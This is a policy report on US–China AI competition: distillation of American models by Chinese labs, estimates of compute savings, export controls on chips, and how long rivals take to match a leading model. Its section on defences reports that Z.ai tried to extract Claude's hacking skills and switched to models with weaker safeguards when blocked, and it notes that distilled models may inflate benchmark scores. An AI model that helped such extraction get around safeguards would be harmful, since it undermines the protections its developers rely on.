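Chinese labs got some help from Claude that was not distillation in the ordinary sense. Alibaba used it to develop software for its own reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek used it to grade answers, so that the grades could serve as rewards in training its own models.

### How far to trust the accusers

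Anthropic has commercial and political reasons to make these accusations. Cheap Chinese models compete with Claude, and the company has long campaigned for export controls. Those controls look ineffective if Chinese labs caught up by inventing better methods, but they may be working if the labs caught up by copying, which would also give the government a reason to restrict access to models. Anthropic drew that conclusion in its February report, writing that Chinese advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". In a later policy paper, it argued that stopping distillation and closing the gaps in export controls could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

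Fortune (2026) reported the accusation alongside Anthropic's own agreement to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had sued it over copyright. Similarly, The Economist reports that few Chinese researchers think it is wrong to train on American models, because American labs built those models on text they took freely from the internet. This is a good reply to the charge of theft, but it is irrelevant to how much the copying helped.

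The claim that the campaigns happened has some independent support. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity, though, like Anthropic, they compete with Chinese labs. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The agencies may have relied partly on the companies' evidence. But Anthropic named the labs, gave counts, and said it had traced some accounts to particular researchers, so it would have risked a lot by inventing the campaigns. Its claims about how much the campaigns helped the Chinese labs deserve more suspicion.

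The technology blog Interconnected objected that people had turned an accusation against three labs into a claim that all of China distils. The objection was fair after the February report, but by September Anthropic had named seven companies, including the developers of most of the leading Chinese models.

Chinese documents confirm that distilling American models is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, an article The Straits Times carried in November 2026. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training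 material in languages other than Chinese.

These documents are valuable because the people who wrote them had no reason to exaggerate what they took from American companies. But the examples Reuters describes involve small amounts of data, mostly for smaller models, and we can learn little from them about what went into the best models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

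### How much compute does distillation save?

Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute could catch up by using their compute more efficiently. A new method helps them catch up only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders. If it doubles everyone's efficiency, the leaders still have a tenfold advantage.

Ho doubted that such labs would invent better methods faster than their rivals. DeepSeek's compressed attention memory and its form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute are real inventions, and having few chips encourages a lab to take risks on efficiency. But a lab needs compute to test whether an idea works at scale, and American companies can pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. DeepSeek also publishes its inventions, so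 American labs can use them too.

Ho then considered whether followers could rely on copying the leaders' methods. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and several labs built reasoning models within months of o1. But even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept improving.

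Distillation was the most promising of the three because it mainly helps whoever is behind. On GPQA, the distilled Qwen models did as well as ordinary ones with several times as much pre-training, and on MATH they matched ones with a hundred or more times as much. The large difference between these results made Ho suspicious of both, so he looked for broader evidence. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe, so it reduced the training tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

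Ho concluded that distillation can probably cut the compute needed several-fold, but not tenfold. He called this a weak guess, and the evidence mixes savings in data with savings in parameters. He also warned that distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than in general use, which could partly explain why Chinese models tend to score worse on private tests than on public ones. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios similarly wrote in an April 2026 memo that products made this way can appear to perform comparably "on select benchmarks", according to ASIS International.

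### From compute to months

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, converted the savings into time. ChinaTalk summarises its calculation:

1. The top American labs have access to about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
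3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, an estimate based on evidence such as the R1 experiment.

A 16-fold increase in compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. Recovering 6.5 months is therefore like having two more doublings, or four times the compute. That agrees well with Epoch AI's "several times, but not ten". A tenfold saving would recover almost 11 months.

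The remaining 6.5 months also match the lag most people measure. This match is weaker support than it seems, because the total would be the same if some of the recovered months came from better Chinese methods. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs are more efficient, for the reasons Ho gave, but nobody has measured their efficiency separately.

The calculation is also sensitive to the first two steps. Estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imply a smaller American advantage. The group estimates that China has about 15% of the world's AI compute and that countries other than America and China have 10%. That leaves America with 75%, five times China's share. But these figures compare countries, and much of each country's compute does not belong to the labs that build the best models. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put American labs' advantage at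 ten to a hundred times, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

Estimates of how many months a compute advantage is worth differ just as much. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* treats a tenfold compute advantage as a lead of one to two years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* implies a much shorter lead. It suggests that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability may halve every two months, in which case a follower with a sixteenth of the compute would need eight months to reach that level.

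The table shows the lead in months that each combination predicts before any distillation:

| American compute advantage | MIRI | Institute for Progress | Astral Codex Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 5 | 8 | 8 to 17 |
| 10 times | 7 | 11 | 12 to 24 |
| 16 times | 8 | 13 | 14 to 29 |
| 100 times | 13 | 22 | 24 to 48 |

If the true lag is seven months, distillation and everything else that helps Chinese labs could be saving them anywhere from no time to well over a year. The top left of the table is the least plausible part. MIRI's rate comes from the models that reached each level with the least compute. Some of those may have learned from stronger models, so MIRI's column may already include part of the benefit of distillation. The five-to-one ratio compares countries, but comparing labs would be better. About six months is therefore a reasonable estimate, but it could easily be off by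 a factor of two.

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in The Economist, reached a similar conclusion from a smaller estimate of the lag. The article puts Chinese models three to six months behind American ones, and Khan estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, which would add as much as six months.

Estimates of the benefit from distillation leave out the other ways of learning from the leaders. ChinaTalk calls all the savings from trailing a leader "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding close behind someone else. Drafting also includes reading about techniques that have already worked, hiring people who know them, stealing secrets, and buying training tasks and datasets months later at a fraction of the original price. ChinaTalk therefore estimates that the total benefit is somewhat more than 6.5 months, and that China would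 be 13 or 14 months behind without any drafting.

### ByteDance's ban

In July 2026 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told its AI division to stop distilling other companies' models. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. LatePost, a Chinese technology publication, gave another reason, which was that copying Claude would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap, but the company would struggle to go further. AI Under Heaven, which describes both reports, notes that Liang raised a similar worry at DeepSeek in July 2024, when he said China would always be a follower unless it became more original.

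Zhang admitted that the ban was making ByteDance fall behind, according to The Economist. This is some of the best evidence that distillation matters, because the head of a Chinese lab had little to gain by saying so. But he didn't say how far behind, and ByteDance can wait because it makes its money elsewhere. Chinese start-ups that need to sell their models now may not be able to. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some labs distilled Claude instead of building their own infrastructure "just to be fast", because they were short of chips and good data.

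If ByteDance keeps to the ban, its next few models will show what a large Chinese lab can do without copying answers directly. It will still be able to learn from American research and from other Chinese labs' distilled models.

### Can American labs stop it?

Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences in 2026. Both now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated systems to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic can also demand proof of identity from suspicious accounts, and it has started charging for requests that Claude refuses because they look like distillation. The Economist reports that the measures might cost Anthropic 5% to 7% of its revenue.

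Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says that testers' success rate at recovering its models' hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to less than 1%. Both companies are reporting on their own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. In November, Tom's Hardware cited a report in The Information that DeepSeek was having trouble with the new restrictions.

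The difference between a 90% and a 99% cut in the data a lab can collect matters because distillation doesn't need much data. If a lab had been collecting 100 billion tokens, as MiniMax may have done, a 90% cut would leave it with 10 billion, more than twice what Epoch AI says it takes to distil R1. A 99% cut would leave 1 billion. The remaining data would also be less useful if it contained answers without the reasoning behind them.

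Hiding the reasoning works best for problems like mathematics, where the answer may be a single number, and less well for programming. ChinaTalk explains that when a developer uses Claude to write software, many of the model's actions happen on the developer's computer, where they are visible. A Chinese lab can save the code and the sequence of actions, run tests to find which attempts worked, and train on those. Researchers have also shown that a model can learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and that student models improve greatly when trained on the reconstructions.

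Keeping a model private is the surest defence against distillation. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is publicly available. Z.ai tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable 5, which is on general sale. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up because of the model's safeguards and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which Z.ai judged to have weaker protections. One American lab's defences may therefore do little to slow a Chinese follower while another sells a model that is nearly as good and easier to copy.

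## How much do Chinese labs depend on American chips?

Chinese labs probably get most of their computing power from American chips, and Chinese-made chips are unlikely to replace them this decade. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese labs have made up part of the shortfall by buying Nvidia chips legally, smuggling them into China and, above all, renting them in other countries. The US government restricted these rentals in November 2026.

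### The chips DeepSeek used, and the chips it may have

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in autumn 2022. The first limits applied to chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which matches its H100 in computing power but exchanges data more slowly. The H800 failed a new test that the Commerce Department introduced in October 2023. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the new test replaced connection speed with performance density, which is roughly computing power per unit of chip area.

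Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, does arithmetic at only about a seventh of the H100's speed, which makes it poor for training. But its memory is slightly faster than the H100's, so it is good at running existing models.

| Chip | Could Nvidia sell it to China? | DeepSeek's supply |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Until autumn 2022 | About 10,000, which High-Flyer bought in 2021 |
| H100 | Not since autumn 2022 | About 10,000, on SemiAnalysis's estimate |
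| H800 | Until October 2023 | 2,048 for V3, according to DeepSeek; about 10,000 on SemiAnalysis's estimate |
| H20 | Until April 2025, and again from July 2025 | About 30,000, if they make up the rest of SemiAnalysis's 50,000 |

DeepSeek has confirmed only the chips it used for particular runs, such as the 2,048 H800s that trained V3. A Chinese company could lawfully have bought that many before October 2023, so V3 is not evidence that DeepSeek broke the rules. V3 does suggest that the 2022 test was badly chosen, because DeepSeek's engineers worked around the H800's slow connections between chips.

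The 10,000 H100s are more suspicious. If they were in China, somebody probably smuggled them in, but SemiAnalysis's estimate covers all the chips DeepSeek had access to, and DeepSeek could have rented some abroad. Separately, ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) mentions reporting that DeepSeek was still using smuggled Nvidia chips to train later models at the end of that year.

### Buying and smuggling

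The US government stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In January 2026 it went further and let Nvidia apply, case by case, to sell the H200, a chip one generation behind the best. The Institute for Progress reports that Chinese companies had by then ordered more than two million H200s, which together have about as much computing power as a lab the size of OpenAI.

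Those orders don't show how many chips Chinese companies received. According to 80,000 Hours, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying them, to protect China's own chip industry. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* notes that the Chinese government had not yet approved imports.

Selling H200s to China could also leave American labs with fewer chips. The H200 uses the same scarce memory as Nvidia's newer B200, and the Institute for Progress calculates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. Because the B200 is much more powerful, the computing power lost would be 1.7 times what China gained. The estimate assumes that memory makers cannot increase their output at all, so the real loss is probably smaller.

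Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI work in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. These cards are normally used for gaming and design, but they are a legal substitute for data-centre chips because they fall just under the export limits. They lack the fast memory and connections of data-centre chips, so a million of them are much less useful for training than a million H200s.

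Smuggling is harder to measure. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*, an Economist article from the summer of 2025, reports that $1 billion worth of banned chips had entered China since April. At $20,000 to $40,000 each, that would be 25,000 to 50,000 chips in a few months. Amodei had thought smugglers could hide that many.

80,000 Hours describes one smuggling network that moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Its members replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Enforcement seems to help. After Malaysia, under US pressure, began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

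### Renting chips abroad

Chinese labs can train models on American chips that they rent abroad. 80,000 Hours considers this the largest channel for access to those chips. ByteDance uses a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle, but most of the rented computing power is in Southeast Asia.

In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers and planned to fly home with the trained model. At the usual eight chips per server, they had rented about 2,400 chips, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3.

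Lawyers disagree about whether this renting was legal. The October 2023 rules banned exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rules did not expressly cover renting out the chips' computing power. In 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew a broader Biden-era rule and said it would not enforce restrictions that would have limited such services. Companies concluded that they could rent the computing power of chips they were barred from buying. The department now maintains that large-scale renting has been illegal since 2023, a claim the article treats sarcastically.

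### Why Huawei cannot fill the gap

Huawei's main 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* rates one version of the Ascend higher, between the H100 and the H200, possibly because it can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which those older Nvidia chips do not support. Nvidia's current B300 does almost seven times as much 4-bit arithmetic as the Ascend.

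The Dutch company ASML makes all of the best machines for printing chips, and since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have stopped it from selling its most advanced ones to China. So Huawei's chip manufacturer, SMIC, has to print the finest patterns in several passes with older machines. Epoch AI puts SMIC's leading process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until at least 2030.

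For now, memory limits Huawei even more. An AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data, so the best ones sit beside high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another. Chinese firms bought more than ten million foreign stacks before the United States banned their sale in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year:

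| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

80,000 Hours writes that Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its 2026 chips. That figure probably counts only the 240,000 chips in the table with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, out of a total of 1.5 million. If the slower memory is also Chinese, as Epoch AI thinks likely, the share is about two-thirds, though half of all the chips use this slower memory.

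Even Huawei's earlier progress depended on foreign suppliers. A teardown of its best 2025 chip found processors from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI also found that if Huawei smuggled in ten times the domestic supply of this memory that year, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would be only 11% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, more than most people expected, and still put its output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

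These forecasts could be too pessimistic about Huawei, which compensates for weak chips by linking more of them together. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips into one system, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. But the Huawei system draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia one, according to Tom's Hardware. A larger Huawei system, due at the end of 2026, is meant to link 8,192 chips, but data will travel more slowly between distant chips than between neighbours.

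### DeepSeek on Huawei's chips

Huawei's hardware has done better at running DeepSeek's models than at training them. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) report running R1 on Huawei's 384-chip system. R1 is a mixture of experts, so they could put a single expert on each processor and use the system's fast connections to send tokens between processors. Each chip generated 1,943 tokens a second while serving many users at once.

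That was more efficient, relative to the chips' theoretical speed, than published results for R1 on the H100 and for DeepSeek's own service on the H800. The team also converted R1 to 8-bit whole numbers and found it about as accurate as DeepSeek's official version on 16 benchmarks. But most of the researchers work for Huawei, and the efficiency comparison doesn't account for the chips' price or electricity use.

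Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and a fault in one can interrupt the rest. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model called R2 on Ascends, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI blames Huawei's software, which is much less mature than Nvidia's and makes the chips hard to use.

DeepSeek and Z.ai have continued to work with Huawei on Ascend systems, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). It is unclear how much DeepSeek used those systems to train V4, its April 2026 model. V4 evidently did not settle whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to leading Western performance. Eight months after its release, the technology consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out.

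### Fifty times, sixteen times, two-thirds

In late 2026, people used three statistics to describe China's dependence. 80,000 Hours repeated all of them:

- The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.
- It has about 16 times as much.
- About two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power will come from American chips by the end of 2027.

The 50-fold figure probably comes from the Institute for Progress. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites the Institute for Progress's estimate that American production in 2026 will equal 6.89 million B300 chips and Huawei's will equal 62,000 to 160,000. American production would then be 43 to 111 times Huawei's, so 50 is towards the cautious end. "Makes" is imprecise, because TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips, mostly in Taiwan. Comparing American production with Huawei's alone also exaggerates the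 difference, because China has other chip designers, such as Cambricon.

ChinaTalk reports the figure of 16 as the Institute for Progress's estimate for the top labs. 80,000 Hours applied it to the two countries as a whole, but the ratio between the countries is only about five according to the AI Futures Project's figures.

A sixteenfold gap is plausible between individual labs. The AI Futures Project put Google's share of the world's advanced computing power at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5% to 10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. By those estimates, OpenAI has at least five to ten times as much as DeepSeek and Google at least 15 times as much, though Google doesn't use all of its share for AI. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, another Economist article, carried by the Hindustan Times, makes the stronger claim that America's tech giants each have more advanced chips than all their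 Chinese competitors combined.

| What the ratio compares | American advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's and Huawei's 2026 output | about 25 times | Epoch AI |
| The same, with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | nearly 200 times | Epoch AI |
| American and Huawei's 2026 output | 43 to 111 times | Institute for Progress, in Feith |
| Top labs' access to computing power | about 16 times | Institute for Progress, in ChinaTalk |
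| All computing power in each country | about 5 times | AI Futures Project |

The ratios for production are much larger than those for access because China obtains so many American chips. If Chinese labs could get only Chinese chips from now on, their disadvantage would grow towards the ratios in the top rows of the table, though not immediately, because they could keep using the Nvidia chips they already have.

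The two-thirds figure is the hardest to check, because 80,000 Hours doesn't explain the calculation. It covers all the computing power in use, including Nvidia chips from earlier years, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with forecasts of domestic suppliers' share of a single year's sales. Tom's Hardware cites a projection that these suppliers would win about half of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026, and Sun, in *China’s quest for AI self-reliance undeterred by Trump’s new action plan*, reports an estimate of 55% by 2027. The two-thirds forecast also predates the November rule, so if it counts rented chips it may now be too high.

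### The rule of November 2026

A Commerce Department rule on renting chips took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It can also apply to chips already installed in such data centres. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s.

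A lab could still repeat the V3 run on 750 chips without a licence, but it would take about five months instead of two. The V3 cluster was almost three times that size, and its H800s do as much arithmetic as H100s. Flagship models have grown a great deal since then. Z.ai designed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as V3.

A Chinese lab cannot easily avoid the rule by paying a foreign company to train its models. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the licence requirement also covers computing power that others use to train models for Chinese companies. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and the department will decide case by case.

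Most of what is known about the effects comes from the Reuters investigation that reported the delay to GLM-5.5. The investigation, which The Business Times carried a week after the rule took effect, relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies. They said Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Later articles by other outlets repeat these claims without independently confirming them.

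The new rule can hardly explain why GLM-5.5 was behind schedule in November. One of the sources blamed the delay partly on American labs' defences against distillation, and said the rule could delay the launch further. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the defences to slow updates to existing models first, while the limits on renting will do more damage to the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models.

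Moonshot is more exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers foreign suppliers. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters report, adds that supplies inside China could not fully replace what Moonshot rents abroad. The company plans to approach Chinese chipmakers and is looking for capacity in Europe, though European capacity alone would not solve the problem because the rule applies worldwide. It has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. At recent prices of about $7.50 an hour for a B300, that money would have rented roughly 2,300 chips for a year.

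If Moonshot released a flagship every 12 months instead of every six, the average age of its newest flagship would rise from three months to six. Its average lag would therefore grow by three months even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before, which it probably wouldn't with fewer chips. But the 12-month figure assumes that Moonshot loses all overseas access, which the case-by-case licences may prevent. Other Chinese labs might also release flagships in the meantime. Triolo told VOA that Alibaba also depends heavily on overseas data centres, but that other developers train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips.

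Other customers will use the chips that Chinese labs give up. Data centres in Asia are already sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand, according to The Business Times, and the price of renting a B300 fell by 7% in the weeks after the end of October. American labs are short of chips, so the rule could widen their lead by speeding them up as well as by slowing Chinese labs.

### Do the controls hold China back or push it forward?

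At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Chinese AI executives named limited computing power and American export controls as major obstacles, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Lin Junyang of Alibaba put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful about catching up in that time but considered the lack of advanced chip-making machines the main technical hurdle.

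The shortage affects customers too. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it admitted within days that the service was extremely slow. As the Economist article in Mint points out, Chinese labs have partly got around this by publishing their models' parameters, which lets American hosting companies run the models on chips the labs cannot buy.

Chinese labs have so few chips partly because of export controls, but Chan told a House committee in written testimony that a lack of capital also constrains them, especially the start-ups. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Without the controls, these companies would buy more Nvidia chips, but most of them could not afford anything like an American lab's supply. The most likely exceptions are the large technology companies and perhaps DeepSeek, whose chief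 executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been its problem, but that chip bans were.

Critics of the controls argue that scarcity has made Chinese engineers more inventive and given Huawei customers it would not otherwise have had. Both points have some merit. DeepSeek's methods for saving memory and hiding the delays from slow connections were useful because it had weaker chips. Epoch AI describes how Huawei could benefit from having Chinese labs as customers. Labs that push Huawei's Ascend chips to their limits expose faults in the software, Huawei fixes them, and the improved chips attract more labs. Nvidia gained much of its own software advantage this way.

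For the next few years, however, having more customers will not enable Huawei to make many more chips, because its output depends on memory and chip-making machines, which export controls also restrict. Perry World House adds that China would pursue self-sufficiency anyway, because it knows the United States could cut off its supply at any time. On that view, selling China more Nvidia chips would help its labs now without making it give up on Huawei.

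Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, and China to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later. Epoch AI's figures suggest that the second change is a long way off. Even in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. If the capabilities that most worry safety-focused labs arrive before then, China's own chips will come too late to have much effect on who develops those capabilities first.

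## What would happen if one American lab stopped?

Another American lab would probably reach the same capability within about three months. Since early 2024, rivals have typically taken that long to match a record-setting model, and in 16 of 17 cases the first to do so was another American company. The exception was DeepSeek's R1, which matched one of OpenAI's first reasoning models five weeks before any American rival did.

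### Removing one lab from the record

Epoch AI publishes release dates and ECI scores that allow a rough estimate of the delay a lab's absence would have caused. For a model that set a record, the delay is the time between its release and the release of the first model from another American lab that scored at least as high. This assumes the other labs would have kept to their real release dates. The same calculation with Chinese models shows how long China took to reach that level.

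The delays in this table are this reference's own calculation, not Epoch's. They use the scores as of 1 September 2026, and the newest models in the data came out on 13 August.

| Record model | ECI | First match from another American lab | Delay (months) | First Chinese match | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | 126.2 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 11.6 | Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 18.2 |
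| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) | 130.0 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | 2.8 | DeepSeek-V3 | 6.2 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI, September 2024) | 136.6 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 5.4 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 (OpenAI, December 2024) | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 3.4 | Qwen3 Thinking (Alibaba) | 7.2 |
| o3 (OpenAI, April 2025) | 147.1 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 7.1 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 9.4 |
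| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 3.4 | GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google, November 2025) | 153.1 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 0.8 | Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI, December 2025) | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 4.1 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 7.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, June 2026) | 162.5 | none by 13 August | over 2.1 | none by 13 August | over 2.1 |

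After GPT-4, 17 models set a new record between February 2024 and June 2026, and the table includes eight of them. Across all 17, another American lab caught up after a median of about three months. Chinese labs took a median of between six and seven months, close to the average gap that Epoch found by a different method.

Some of the delays depend on tiny differences in scores. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, scored 0.15 points below o3. If it had matched o3, the delay from OpenAI's absence in that row would have been less than three months instead of seven. In a slightly older set of scores from Epoch AI, the two models were tied. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.09 points below GPT-5.2 Pro, and matching it would have cut that delay from 126 days to 56.

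If a rival within one point counts as having caught up, the median delay for all 17 falls to about seven weeks. The three-month figure is probably too long, because record benchmark scores often include a little luck, which rivals must also match under the stricter rule.

Claude Fable 5 is Anthropic's only 2026 record in these data, and it is doubtful. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 161.7 seven weeks earlier, less than a point below Fable 5, whose margin of error runs from 159 to 166. GPT-5.5 Pro was slightly ahead in Epoch's older scores. On this evidence, the best public model of June 2026 would have been about as capable if Anthropic had not existed.

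If Fable 5's lead was real, OpenAI had probably closed it by 9 September. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that day that GPT-6 Astra had tied with Fable 5.1, Anthropic's next version, on the Artificial Analysis index. Removing Anthropic would therefore cause a delay of between zero and three months.

### How quickly the lead changes

GPT-4 was the highest-scoring model for 352 days. No model since has led for as long as 100 days, and Epoch found that the 17 later leaders held the top spot for a median of about seven weeks.

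This makes the labs look more interchangeable than they are, because a company often replaces its own model at the top. In the September data, the lead moved to a different company in only nine of the 17 changes. OpenAI made 12 of the record models, Anthropic three and Google two. OpenAI also held the lead continuously for more than six months after releasing o1-mini, for seven months from April 2025, and for almost six months from December 2025.

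OpenAI's exit would have caused the longest delays. The median wait for another American lab to catch up was 3.4 months across OpenAI's 12 records, while OpenAI beat Google's two records after 16 and 23 days. A safety-focused lab that usually comes second or third can truthfully say that its departure would hardly change the date of the next record. OpenAI came first most often, so it has less basis for the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway.

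### Would R1 have been the next reasoning model?

If OpenAI's models had never existed and everyone else had released their models on the same dates, DeepSeek's R1 would have been the highest-scoring model in the world from 20 January to 24 February 2025, when Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have passed it. This is the best evidence in the data that China had become the "someone else" who would replace an American lab.

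However, this result depends on which o1 model is used for comparison. Google released an updated version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, its reasoning model, one day after R1. It scored 136.2, above the 135.8 of o1-preview, the first version of o1, but just below o1-mini's 136.6. So DeepSeek reached o1-preview's level one day before Google and o1-mini's level five weeks before Anthropic. Google matched the full o1 at the end of March 2025, almost four months before any Chinese lab.

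Google had released the first version of Flash Thinking on 19 December 2024, according to AI Stats, a website that collects benchmark results. That was a month before R1, but DeepSeek had put a preview called R1-Lite on its chat site in November. Epoch's data do not include a score for either early version, so we can't tell from them which was better.

DeepSeek was probably the first lab to follow OpenAI with a reasoning model, by a narrow margin. If OpenAI had been absent, reaching o1-mini's level would have taken 4.3 months longer, or 5.4 months longer without DeepSeek. For the other 16 records, Chinese labs make no difference to the delay, because another American lab matched each record before they did.

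### Why the other labs' dates would move

The calculation assumes that the remaining labs would have released the same models on the same days. R1 gives reason to doubt this. DeepSeek released it 130 days after OpenAI's o1-preview demonstrated that training a model to reason at length works. DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic would all have lacked that demonstration without OpenAI.

Epoch's trend lines suggest how much the discovery of reasoning training could have mattered. The ECI frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. If no lab had discovered the method and progress had continued on the slower line, models would have reached o1's score in about April 2026, 16 months after o1 instead of the 3.4 months in the table.

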